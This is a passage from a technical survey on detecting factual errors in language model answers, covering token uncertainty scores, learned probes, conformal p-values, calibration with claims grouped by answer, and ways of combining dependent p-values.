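At a false alarm rate of 10 percent on LongFact, the linear probe detected 65 percent of the wrong entities and entropy detected 30 percent. The training data contained no HealthBench prompts, so the medical result is evidence of transfer. But the labels for the long-answer tests came from the same automatic process as the training labels, so learning the labeller's systematic mistakes would raise a probe's score. On MATH, each solution's score was the highest value in it. Longer solutions have more chances of a high value and are more often wrong, so length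 may explain part of that result.

On short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes. Probes trained on short answers, which take much less work to label, were about 0.10 behind specialised probes on long answers. Probes transferred better between models, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 when they scored another model's text, although this requires running the text through the model the probe was trained for.

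Hidden states should also be weighted differently from token probabilities. Snel and Oh found that the entropy signal is concentrated in the first wrong token, but later hidden states can carry information from earlier ones. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore gives the last token of a reasoning step 2.7 times the weight of the first. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on these weighted states detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.88, versus 0.82 with a plain average over all the reasoning so far. The two versions differ in both the weights and the amount of text, so the weights may account for only part of the gain.

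### Do the probabilities matter, or only their number?

In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked why selecting tokens helps. They studied UQAC, a method that follows a model's attention backwards from its final answer to select relevant tokens in the reasoning, then multiplies their probabilities. Like any product of probabilities, this score falls as the number of tokens grows.

They kept the selected tokens and replaced each one's probability with the average over the whole solution. Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.67. In a smaller test, they used one constant for all solutions by a model on a given dataset, so that only the number of selected tokens could vary. Calibration was still generally better than with the tokens' own probabilities, so those probabilities added little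 or nothing here. Selecting tokens also looks doubtful as a way to rank answers, because the average probability of all tokens had a higher AUROC, 0.73.

The researchers then ran a second, smaller model over the same solution and instead counted "divergent" tokens, where the two models' predictions for the next token differed strongly. Confidence starts at 0.95 with no divergent tokens and falls linearly to 0.05 with ten or more. This count alone had an average AUROC of 0.75. Adding the average token probability raised it to 0.81, so probabilities did help when combined with a better choice of tokens.

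The count had an average calibration error of 0.13, while three standard scores that use all tokens had errors between 0.33 and 0.42. This large gap may not appear in normal use, because the researchers measured it on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. On such a sample, a constant confidence of 0.95 has an error of 0.45, and a useless constant of 0.5 has an error of zero. Gemma 3 27B actually solved 89 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and at that rate the constant 0.95 would be off by only 0.06.

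### How many labels justify a learned rule

None of these studies establishes a minimum number of labels for scoring claims. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten examples of the rarer outcome per feature. By this rule of thumb, the 30-feature model of Moslonka and colleagues would need 300 wrong answers. If 15 percent of answers are wrong, that means labelling about 2,000 answers, which is consistent with their estimate that a realistic training set has hundreds to thousands of examples. Fitting a model with three features, such as the product, the lowest probability and the number of tokens, would need only 30 wrong answers.

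Showing that a learned rule is better than a fixed one requires many labeled claims. With 100 wrong and 100 correct claims in the test set, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07, as large as many of the gains above. Comparing both rules on the same claims reduces the margin of error for their difference, but claims from the same answer are not independent, which increases it. A team with fewer than about 100 wrong claims should therefore keep a fixed rule, while a team with a few hundred can try learning a rule from a handful of features.

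A probe has thousands of weights and needs more varied data. For three of their models, Obeso and colleagues used only 2,000 labelled long answers per model, and the probes with adapters still reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact. Each long answer contains many entities, so 2,000 of them provide far more supervision than 2,000 labelled claims. Given their finding about transfer between models, a team can also start from their public labels and keep its own for testing.

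### Detecting a rule that has learned length or topic

A learned rule can score well because long claims, or claims about obscure people, are more often wrong in the training data. Such a rule may be useful while the mix of claims stays the same, but it can't tell which of two similar claims is wrong. These checks help to find the problem:

1. **Fit a rule without uncertainty.** Use only the number of tokens and the subject. If it has an AUROC of 0.74 and the full rule has 0.76, the token scores add little.
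2. **Remove the token scores but keep their number.** Following Li and colleagues, replace every token's score with the same constant and refit the rule. For a rule with several features, also try exchanging scores between claims of equal length. If the AUROC barely changes, the rule depends on length or on the words.
3. **Compare similar claims.** Calculate the AUROC using only pairs of right and wrong claims with about the same length, then only pairs from the same answer. The second comparison removes most differences in topic.
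4. **Hold out whole groups.** Train without one subject or one model, and test on the missing group. Splitting claims at random would leave the same subjects, and often the same answers, on both sides.

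## Turning uncertainty scores into p-values

A fixed or learned rule gives each claim a score, but the score alone isn't enough to set a monitor's threshold. A product of 0.034, for example, may be common or very rare among correct claims. P-values solve this by putting every score on the same scale. To compute them, a team needs a clearly stated null hypothesis and labelled claims for comparison.

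### Why a token's probability is not a p-value

The probability a model gives to the token it writes can't be used directly as a p-value. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A p-value must be 0.3 or less no more than 30 percent of the time, but the written token's probability is 0.3 or less whenever the model writes the second or third token, which happens 40 percent of the time. With more alternatives, the gap can be much larger. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the written token always has a probability of 0.001, so a monitor that treated this as a p-value would flag every token.

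The fix is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the one the model wrote. In the example, the sums are 1, 0.4 and 0.1. A sum of 0.4 or less occurs 40 percent of the time and a sum of 0.1 occurs 10 percent of the time, as a p-value requires. This works only if the model samples its tokens with these probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the sum is always 1 because the model always picks the most likely token.

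However, the null hypothesis here is that the model drew the token from its own distribution, which is true of every token it samples, including those in false claims. In the false claim about Marsh, "1962" was the most probable candidate at its position, so its p-value is 1. A small p-value would show only that the model drew an improbable token.

This kind of null hypothesis is useful for identifying who wrote a text. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) test whether a particular model wrote each sentence of an article. They compare the sentence's average surprisal with that of model-written sentences of the same length, and treat a small p-value as a sign of human editing. Their null hypothesis holds for any sentence the model wrote, whether the sentence is true or false.

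### Two null hypotheses about a claim

A test of truth needs a null hypothesis about truth, and there are two candidates:

| Null hypothesis | Claims to compare with | Meaning of a small p-value | What the monitor may do | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This claim is correct" | Correct ones | Riskier than almost all correct claims | Flag the claim | Flagging a correct claim |
| "This claim is false" | False ones | Safer than almost all false claims | Accept the claim | Accepting a false claim |

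An editor who doesn't want to waste time on false alarms should use "this claim is correct" as the null hypothesis. In medicine or law, accepting a false claim may be the worse error. *FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues) therefore limits the probability of classifying a false answer as truthful, and lets the model decline questions that don't pass the test. Calibrating this way requires labeling more claims, because false claims are usually scarcer than correct ones. If 15 percent of claims are false, a team must label about 660 claims to find 99 false ones.

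Failing to reject the hypothesis "this claim is correct" does not show that the claim is true. If the score carries no information about truth, a test at the 5 percent level leaves 95 percent of false claims unflagged. Even a useful score leaves many false claims unflagged. In *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, Ye (2025) tests each option of a question against the null hypothesis "this option is the true answer". Ye ran this test at the 10 percent level with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The test rejected the true answer to 8.8 percent of questions and left an average of 1.98 options per question, so about half of the remaining options were wrong.

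A team can also run both tests on the same claim. If the score is typical of both correct and false claims, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, and the verdict should be "undecided".

### The conformal p-value

We rarely know the exact distribution of scores for correct claims, but we can compare a new score with a sample of them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a p-value that uses only ranks. Let S be the risk score of the new claim, and let S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub> be the scores of n correct claims in a calibration set. If higher scores mean more risk, the conformal p-value is

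$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

For example, the false claim about Marsh has a total surprisal of 3.37. If 4 of 99 correct claims have a total at least that high, its p-value is (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05, and a monitor at the 5 percent level flags it. To test the null hypothesis "this claim is false", we instead count the false claims whose scores are at most S.

The proof of validity is short. Suppose the new claim is correct and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution doesn't change when we reorder them. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. If it is the k-th highest, then k − 1 calibration scores lie above it and p = k/(n + 1). So p is at most t exactly when k is at most t(n + 1), and

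$$P(p \le t) = \frac{\lfloor t(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le t,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula counts an equal score as at least as extreme. The proof doesn't use the shape of the distribution, so the scores can be products, averages or the outputs of a trained detector.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new claim itself. Without it, a claim riskier than every claim in the calibration set would get a p-value of 0, even though a correct claim has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the riskiest.

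### How many calibration scores a test needs

With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which matters when a monitor runs many tests. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. When 40 tokens are tested at an overall level of 5 percent, a token counts as evidence only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40 = 1/800. With fewer than 799 calibration scores, no token can reach that level, however improbable it is. With 799, a token must be more extreme than all of them. Testing every token in an answer of 194 tokens, the average length in the RAGTruth test by Agnimo and colleagues, would require at least 3,879 scores.

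The size of the calibration set also affects how far a team can trust its own threshold. The 5 percent guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false alarm rate for one particular set of independent scores. At the 5 percent level, it is Beta(5, 95) for 99 scores and Beta(50, 950) for 999. About one team in twenty would therefore have a false alarm rate above 9 percent with 99 scores, or above about 6.2 percent with 999.

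*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) shows similar variation in practice. It describes a related method that removes doubtful claims from answers, with a threshold that was fitted on half of the data and tested on the other half. Over 1,000 random splits, the results averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that variation comes from the limited size of the test halves.

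Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter p-value that is valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 percent, but it has lower power. With 1,000 calibration scores, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### Calibrating tokens or calibrating the claim

A team can turn token scores into a p-value for a claim in two ways. It can convert each token's score into a p-value and then merge the p-values, or it can first combine the token scores, using any aggregation rule, and then rank the claim's combined score among the scores of calibration claims.

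Converting tokens first provides more data points, since 100 claims may contain 1,000 tokens, but many rules for merging p-values wrongly assume that the tokens are independent. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a network that reads the tokens as a sequence had an AUROC of 0.84, 0.11 higher than classifiers that judge each token separately. Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values dependent. Bates and colleagues show that, with three new scores for every calibration score, a standard merging test can have a false alarm rate of 20.5 percent instead of 5 percent.

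The Calibrated Entropy Score shows how much can depend on assuming independence. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) pool the token entropies of all correct answers in a calibration set. For a new answer, they compute the share of the pool at or below the answer's mean entropy and the share at or below its highest entropy. The score is the geometric mean of these two shares.

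The shares are not p-values for the whole answer, because a correct answer with 100 independent tokens has a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one entropy above the pool's 95th percentile. Villani and colleagues instead prove a limit on false alarms that shrinks as answers get longer, assuming that the entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution. They found a median correlation of only 0.06 between neighbouring entropies, but in 16 percent of answers it was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

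Their limit can also be too loose to use. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the threshold corresponds to a mean entropy 0.5 above normal. An answer then needs about 645 tokens before the limit falls to 5 percent, but the experiments capped answers at 128 or 256. If entropy were computed from only the top 20 candidates, the answer would need about 54 tokens. In practice, the score also ranked answers no better than perplexity, with a median AUROC of 0.653 versus 0.652 across 80 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers tested the score on the same answers that supplied the pool.

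Combining the token scores into one score per claim before computing a p-value avoids the problem. The proof above requires only that the claim scores be exchangeable. The tokens within a claim can depend on each other in any way, because the same kind of dependence affects the scores of the calibration claims. Even scoring claims by their number of letters would keep the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent, although it would detect few errors.

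The choice of rule therefore affects only power. In the earlier example, only the first token of a seven-token phrase is informative. With a large calibration set and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a rule that uses only that token detects 32 percent of wrong phrases, while a rule that averages all seven tokens detects 12 percent.

The team needs to choose the rule before looking at the calibration scores, and train any learned weights on answers outside the calibration set. If it tries five rules at the 5 percent level and flags a claim whenever any of them does, the false alarm rate can reach 25 percent.

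Token p-values can still help locate an error. Kashtan and Kipnis use sentence p-values this way, and merge them into one statistic for the article. Because sentences depend on each other, they recommend setting the statistic's threshold from complete articles written by the model. The same approach works for claims, since a claim's merged value is itself a score, and ranking it among the merged values of correct claims gives a valid p-value.

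### What must be exchangeable

A correct new claim should be like another draw from the process that produced the correct claims in the calibration set. That process includes the questions, the model and its settings, the method of extracting claims, and the labelling. Scores from biographies of famous people are a poor basis for testing claims about obscure people, whose names are less predictable even when the claims are true. Hu, Zhang and colleagues note in *CoFact* that changes in the inputs often violate this assumption, called exchangeability, in real use. For this reason, Ye calibrated and tested within one subject at a time.

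Exchangeability also limits the false alarm rate only on average over all correct claims. Suppose one correct claim in six contains a rare name. A monitor could flag 20 percent of those claims and 2 percent of the others, and still have an overall false alarm rate of 5 percent. A team that wants the same limit for both groups must calibrate on each group separately.

### Why claims from one answer are not separate samples

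Claims in the same answer share a subject, a prompt and often the same gaps in the model's knowledge, so their scores tend to be similar. Treating them as independent samples can make p-values too small. As an extreme example, suppose the calibration set has 10 answers with 10 correct claims each, and all the claims in an answer have the same score. A correct claim from a new answer has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them. When it does, treating the 100 claims as independent gives it a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. Correct claims would therefore get a p-value this low about 9 percent of the time, instead of about 1 percent.

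Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, study the same problem with pupils from different classrooms. They assume that the classrooms are exchangeable and that the pupils within each classroom are too. Treating answers as classrooms and claims as pupils allows two remedies. The first is to draw a single correct claim at random from each calibration answer and use the ordinary formula. This is valid, but it discards most of the labels, so the result depends more on chance.

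The other remedy keeps every claim but gives each answer the same total weight. With K calibration answers, where answer k has N<sub>k</sub> correct claims with scores S<sub>k1</sub>, S<sub>k2</sub> and so on, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_k}\,\#\{i : S_{ki} \ge S\}}{K+1}.$$

Suppose 19 answers contain 190 correct claims in total. In one answer, 2 of the 4 claims score at least as high as a new claim. In another, 2 of the 10 do, and in the rest, none do. The weighted p-value is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 20 = 0.085. Pooling all the claims would give 5/191 = 0.026, so a monitor at the 5 percent level would flag the new claim. The smallest possible weighted p-value is 1/20, and labelling more answers would lower this minimum, but labelling more claims in the same answers would not.

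Lee and colleagues compared the remedies in a simulation with 10 calibration groups of two items each and a permitted error rate of 20 percent. The error rate was 14 percent with equal weighting and 18 percent with one item drawn per group. Equal weighting without the extra 1 for the new group had an error rate of 23 percent, above the limit. With 50 groups of five, all three methods had error rates between 18.5 and 20.5 percent.

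Sometimes an editor has already checked the first few claims in an answer. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use these checked claims. The method treats the answer as a new group of claims, using half of the checked ones to adapt the score to that group and the rest for calibration. Since the group is incomplete, the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen earlier group and removes that earlier group from the calibration set. The guarantee requires that a group's size carry no information about its scores, and that items within a group be independent draws from the same distribution. Both assumptions are doubtful for claims, because long answers may differ from short ones and uncertainty tends to fall as a text goes on.

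Even with these corrections, each p-value concerns only one claim. If an answer has 12 correct claims and the tests are independent, a 5 percent false alarm rate per claim gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Combining several detectors for one prompt

Conformal p-values can also put different detectors on a common scale. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, used them to combine four detectors, each of which gives a whole prompt one score based on 20 sampled answers. The study therefore doesn't test how to combine tokens or judge claims. Its null hypothesis is that the model is unlikely to give false answers to the prompt.

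Each detector's score gets a p-value from the same 1,000 calibration prompts, all of which the model had answered reliably. The test then sorts the K p-values and flags the prompt if, for any j, the j-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}\cdot\frac{j}{K}.$$

Here α is the permitted false alarm rate and ε is an allowance for chance variation in the calibration set. The sum of fractions in the denominator allows for any dependence between the detectors. For four detectors, α = 0.10 and ε = 0, the thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Two p-values of 0.02 would be enough to flag a prompt, but one would not.

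The researchers tested four models on two sets of questions. The table gives the power at a false alarm rate of 10 percent:

| Detector | What it measures | CoQA | TriviaQA | Mean of all eight results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined test | All four scores | 57–71% | 82–91% | 76% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | Similarity of meaning, on a continuous scale | 61–68% | 85–89% | 75% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | Spread over groups with the same meaning | 56–71% | 78–90% | 75% |
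| Semantic entropy | The same, with a different way of grouping | 51–57% | 76–87% | 67% |
| Lexical similarity | Similarity of wording | 40–73% | 30–57% | 53% |

The combined test was the most powerful in only three of the eight settings, but it was never more than 4.4 percentage points behind the best detector. That is useful because a single detector can rank very differently across datasets. Lexical similarity, for example, was the best detector for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA. However, the combined test's average gain over the spectral eigenvalue alone was only 0.7 percentage points.

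These results don't test the guarantee on false alarms. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli chose the coefficient in the threshold empirically to meet the 10 percent false alarm rate, instead of calculating it from the formula. They also say that 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for the strong theoretical guarantee. When they used 3,000 prompts from both datasets, power rose slightly in most settings, but for Mistral 7B on TriviaQA it fell from 82 to 78 percent. With the datasets mixed, the calibration prompts are also no longer exchangeable with prompts from either one.

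The labels also depend on wording. A sampled answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3 on a standard scale, and a prompt counted as reliable if at least 18 of its 20 answers met this threshold. This method could mark a correct answer in unusual words as an error, or a false answer that repeated most of the reference as correct.

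## Combining p-values when tokens depend on each other

A claim can have several p-values, one for each of its tokens or one for each detector that scored it. A monitor has to merge them into a single p-value for the null hypothesis "this claim is correct". The many formulas for doing this differ mainly in what they assume about dependence between the p-values. Some keep the false alarm rate at its nominal level only if the p-values are independent, but the tokens in a sentence depend on each other.

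A team with enough labelled claims can avoid the problem by merging each claim's token scores in any way and ranking the merged score among those of correct claims. Rules for merging p-values matter when that isn't possible, for example when the team has too few labelled claims or its detectors come with p-values from different calibration sets.

### The rules and their assumptions

Suppose a claim has K p-values, p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>K</sub>, and p<sub>(k)</sub> is the k-th smallest. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

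| Rule | Merged p-value | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | $P(\chi^2_{2K} \ge -2\sum_i \ln p_i)$ | Independence |
| Stouffer | $1-\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_i \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)\right)$ | Independence |
| Bonferroni | $K\,p_{(1)}$ | Any dependence |
| Simes | $\min_k \frac{K}{k}\,p_{(k)}$ | Independence and some kinds of positive dependence |
| Hommel | $\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)\min_k \frac{K}{k}\,p_{(k)}$ | Any dependence |
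| Cauchy combination | $\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac1K\sum_i\tan\left[\left(\tfrac12-p_i\right)\pi\right]\right)$ | Approximately, for very small merged p-values |
| Corrected harmonic mean | $e\ln K \cdot K/\sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$ | Any dependence, if K is more than 2 |
| Corrected geometric mean | $e\left(\prod_i p_i\right)^{1/K}$ | Any dependence |
| Corrected arithmetic mean | $\frac{2}{K}\sum_i p_i$ | Any dependence |

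Any result above 1 counts as 1. The factors for the three means come from *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2018), which combines older results with new ones.

Fisher's rule works because −2 ln p has a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom when p is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sum of independent chi-square variables is also chi-square. Stouffer's rule converts each p-value to a z-score, a value on the scale of the standard normal distribution. The sum of K independent z-scores has a standard deviation of √K, so the rule divides the sum by √K.

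Bonferroni's rule needs no assumption about dependence. Each of the K p-values has a chance of at most α/K of falling to α/K or below, so the chance that at least one does is at most K times that, which is α. *Multiple testing* (2026) contrasts this with Šidák's test, which uses the exact formula for independent p-values and can produce too many false alarms when they depend on each other. If the smallest of six p-values is 0.004, Bonferroni's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.0240 and Šidák's gives 0.0238, so assuming independence gains almost nothing in this case.

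Three of the rules have the same form as common rules for combining token probabilities. Fisher's rule uses the product of the p-values, and Bonferroni's uses the minimum. The geometric mean corresponds to mean surprisal, because its logarithm is the average of the ln p<sub>i</sub>.

The match is only in form, because raw token probabilities are not p-values. In correct claims, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most token probabilities are close to 1. Applied to token probabilities, Fisher's formula gives 0.94 for claim A, the false one about Marsh, and 0.89 for claim B, the true one. A monitor would flag neither, and the false claim would look slightly safer.

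### Two sets of six p-values

The table applies the rules to two invented claims with six tokens each. In the first, two tokens look suspicious and four look ordinary. In the second, all six look slightly suspicious.

| Rule | 0.004, 0.03, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | Six values of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.036 | 0.0025 |
| Stouffer | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Bonferroni | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Simes | 0.024 | 0.08 |
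| Hommel | 0.059 | 0.20 |
| Cauchy combination | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Harmonic mean, uncorrected | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Harmonic mean, corrected | 0.079 | 0.31 |
| Geometric mean, corrected | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Arithmetic mean, corrected | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The corrected harmonic mean in the table is the harmonic mean multiplied by 3.84, the smallest factor that is valid for six p-values. The simpler factor e ln K is 4.87 when K = 6 and would give a combined p-value of 0.10 for the first claim.

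The spread in the first column reflects how much weight each rule gives to the smallest p-values. The Cauchy combination adds up transformed p-values, and the p-value of 0.004 contributes 79.6 to a total of 87.6. The arithmetic mean gives the two small p-values so little weight that setting both to 0 would lower its result only from 0.84 to 0.83. Fisher's rule lies in between, and the two small p-values supply 82 percent of its sum.

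The rules rank differently for the second claim, where every token carries a little evidence. Among the five rules that are valid under any dependence, Bonferroni's gives the smallest combined p-value for the first claim and the largest for the second, while the arithmetic mean does the reverse.

The difference is greater for longer claims. Suppose a claim has 40 tokens, one with a p-value of 0.0005 and 39 with typical values for a correct claim. Bonferroni's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.02. Fisher's rule gives about 0.15, because the low p-value adds 15.2 to a sum in which the others contribute about 78.

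Fisher's and Stouffer's methods give very small p-values for the second claim only because they assume the six tokens are independent. If the tokens were copies of one another, they would contain no more evidence than one token, and the correct combined p-value would be 0.08.

### What dependence does to false alarms

Stouffer's rule shows the effect most simply. If the z-scores of a correct claim are jointly normal and the average correlation between pairs is ρ̄, the merged z-score has the variance

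$$v = 1+(K-1)\bar\rho$$

instead of 1. A test at the 5 percent level flags the claim when the merged z-score exceeds 1.645, so its real false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.645/√v). For 40 tokens:

| Correlation between tokens | v | False alarms at a nominal 5% | Power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.3 for neighbours, 0.09 two tokens apart, and so on | 1.83 | 11% | 76% |
| 0.05 for every pair | 2.95 | 17% | 58% |
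| 0.3 for every pair | 12.7 | 32% | 22% |

The last column assumes that a wrong claim raises every z-score by 0.5 and that the team divides the merged z-score by √v, which restores the 5 percent false alarm rate. The correction can't restore the lost power, because correlated tokens contain less information than independent ones.

A correlation of 0.05 between all pairs causes more false alarms than a correlation of 0.3 that fades with distance. As length increases to 100 tokens, the false alarm rate rises to 38 percent for a correlation of 0.3 between all pairs but stays at about 11 percent for the fading correlation.

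Token scores probably show both patterns. *LoRU* found that correlations fade within a few tokens, but also that some whole answers are more uncertain than others. A level of uncertainty shared across an answer acts like a correlation between all pairs of its tokens. Villani and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.06 between neighbouring entropies, but this gives limited reassurance because they measured it within each answer, where a shared level doesn't show up.

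Fisher's rule has the same weakness. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (Yang and Xue, 2026) simulated 100 p-values with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours that faded with distance. At nominal false alarm rates of 5, 1 and 0.1 percent, Fisher's test had actual rates of 29, 24 and 18 percent. A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem, since the last rate was about 180 times the nominal one. Even when neighbouring scores moved in opposite directions, the actual rate was 10 percent at a nominal 5 percent.

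Checking that the correlation is zero isn't enough either. Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, simulated five test statistics from a multivariate t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Such statistics can be uncorrelated and still become extreme together, because they share an estimate of the spread. With zero correlation, Fisher's test had a false alarm rate of 6.3 percent, slightly above the nominal 5 percent, but the rate was 2.2 percent when the nominal rate was 0.05 percent. A difficult subject could have a similar effect by making all the token scores in a claim more variable.

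Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021) point out in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that a test that assumes independence tests both the hypothesis that the claim is correct and the hypothesis that the p-values are independent. When the test gives a small p-value, the user can't tell which hypothesis is false.

Independence sometimes holds by design. *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting modifications of a language model from its output, applies Fisher's rule to a few text features chosen to be independent. Fisher's rule is also safe for testing whether a model drew its tokens from its own distribution. If it did, each token's p-value is valid whatever the earlier tokens were, which is enough to keep the false alarm rate within its limit. This guarantee doesn't hold when testing the hypothesis "this claim is correct", because an unusual topic can raise the surprisal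 of many tokens in a correct claim.

### The corrections of Brown and Kost

If a team can estimate the dependence, it can correct Fisher's rule for it. Brown proposed a correction in 1975, and Kost and McDermott refined it in 2002. *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (2020) describes both as matching the mean and variance of Fisher's statistic, T = −2 Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>.

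The mean of T is 2K with or without dependence. Its variance is 4K for independent p-values, and dependence adds the covariances:

$$\text{Var}(T) = 4K + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{cov}(-2\ln p_i,\,-2\ln p_j).$$

The correction replaces the chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom by a rescaled one, cχ²<sub>f</sub>, that has the right mean and variance:

$$c = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{4K}, \qquad f = \frac{8K^2}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

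For one-sided p-values from normal statistics with correlation ρ, Kost and McDermott approximate each covariance by 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³.

If every pair of tokens in the claim with two suspicious tokens has a correlation of 0.3, each covariance is 1.04 and the variance of T rises from 24 to 55.3. The corrected distribution has c = 2.30 and f = 5.2, so the six tokens count as 2.6 independent ones. The correction raises Fisher's p-value from 0.036 to about 0.10. For a claim of 40 tokens, the same formula gives the equivalent of 3.6 independent tokens if all pairs have a correlation of 0.3, and about 23 if the correlation fades with distance.

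Estimating the correlations is the hard part. A claim of 40 tokens has 780 pairs of tokens, and the team needs their correlations among correct claims because the test assumes that the claim is correct. Claims also vary in length and wording, so the fifth token of one claim doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another. A workable model might include a correlation that fades with the distance between tokens and another that all tokens in an answer share. The team would have to estimate both from many answers, since a single answer provides only one value of the shared part.

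The Kost–McDermott correction may fail even when the correlations are known exactly. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave it the true correlation matrix of simulated t-distributed statistics, and it still did not keep the false alarm rate at a nominal 0.5 percent. The correction matches only the mean and variance, and distributions that share both can still differ greatly in how often they produce extreme values. Matching the third moment as well, as *Accurate p-Value Calculation* does, improves the approximation, but it takes more computation and still requires a model of the dependence.

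At a nominal 5 percent level, the corrected Fisher test had good power when all the statistics carried evidence, but poor power, sometimes below Bonferroni's, when only a few did.

### Merging without knowing the dependence

The alternative is a rule that holds under any form of dependence. The factors of 2 and e come from the worst case. Suppose that, with probability α, all the p-values of a correct claim lie between 0 and α, and that high and low values balance so that their mean is always the same.

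Between 0 and α, the average of p is α/2. The arithmetic mean can therefore equal α/2 with probability α, so it must be doubled to be a valid p-value. The average of ln p is ln α − 1, so the geometric mean can equal α/e and needs a factor of e. The average of 1/p is infinite, so no fixed factor works for the harmonic mean, and its correction has to grow with the number of p-values.

An example with two p-values shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. Let p<sub>1</sub> be uniform between 0 and 1. If p<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.10, let p<sub>2</sub> be 0.10 − p<sub>1</sub>, and otherwise let p<sub>2</sub> equal p<sub>1</sub>. Each is then a valid p-value, but their mean is at most 0.05 in 10 percent of cases. Vovk and Wang also prove that for such means, a factor too small for some levels is too small for all of them, so a team that only tests at the 5 percent level still needs the full factor.

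The geometric mean of a small set of p-values needs a factor smaller than e, because the worst case requires many p-values. The exact factor is 2 for two p-values, 2.52 for three, and within 1 percent of e for five or more.

Protecting against every form of dependence greatly reduces power. With six p-values, Fisher's rule flags a claim at the 5 percent level when their geometric mean is at most 0.173. The corrected geometric mean rule lowers that threshold to 0.018, about a tenth as high. In simulations by Gui, Mao and colleagues, the corrected rule never exceeded its false alarm limit, but its power was consistently low.

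Vovk, Wang and Wang prove that if a rule for combining p-values is valid under any dependence and ignores their order, its result is never smaller than that of Simes's rule. Suppose that in 3 percent of correct claims, three tokens receive the p-values 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in random order, and that in all other correct claims they each receive 1. Each token's p-value is valid, since it is at most 0.01 in 1 percent of correct claims, at most 0.02 in 2 percent and at most 0.03 in 3 percent. But this set of values occurs in 3 percent of correct claims, so no such rule can give it less than 0.03, which is also Simes's result.

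For the claim with two suspicious tokens, Simes's rule and Bonferroni's both give 0.024, and no rule that treats all tokens alike and allows for any dependence can give a smaller value. For the six values of 0.08, the lower limit is 0.08, and the available rules give values well above it. Some of that gap can be closed. Vovk, Wang and Wang construct the grid harmonic function, a rule that is never worse than Hommel's and was much more powerful in their simulations. They also improve the corrected means. These constructions are based on a link between p-values and averages of e-values, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) covers at length.

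For two p-values, the best rule of this kind is to double the smaller one. Every other such rule sometimes gives a worse result and never a better one. A team that combines two detectors without knowing how they depend on each other can therefore use this rule without looking for another.

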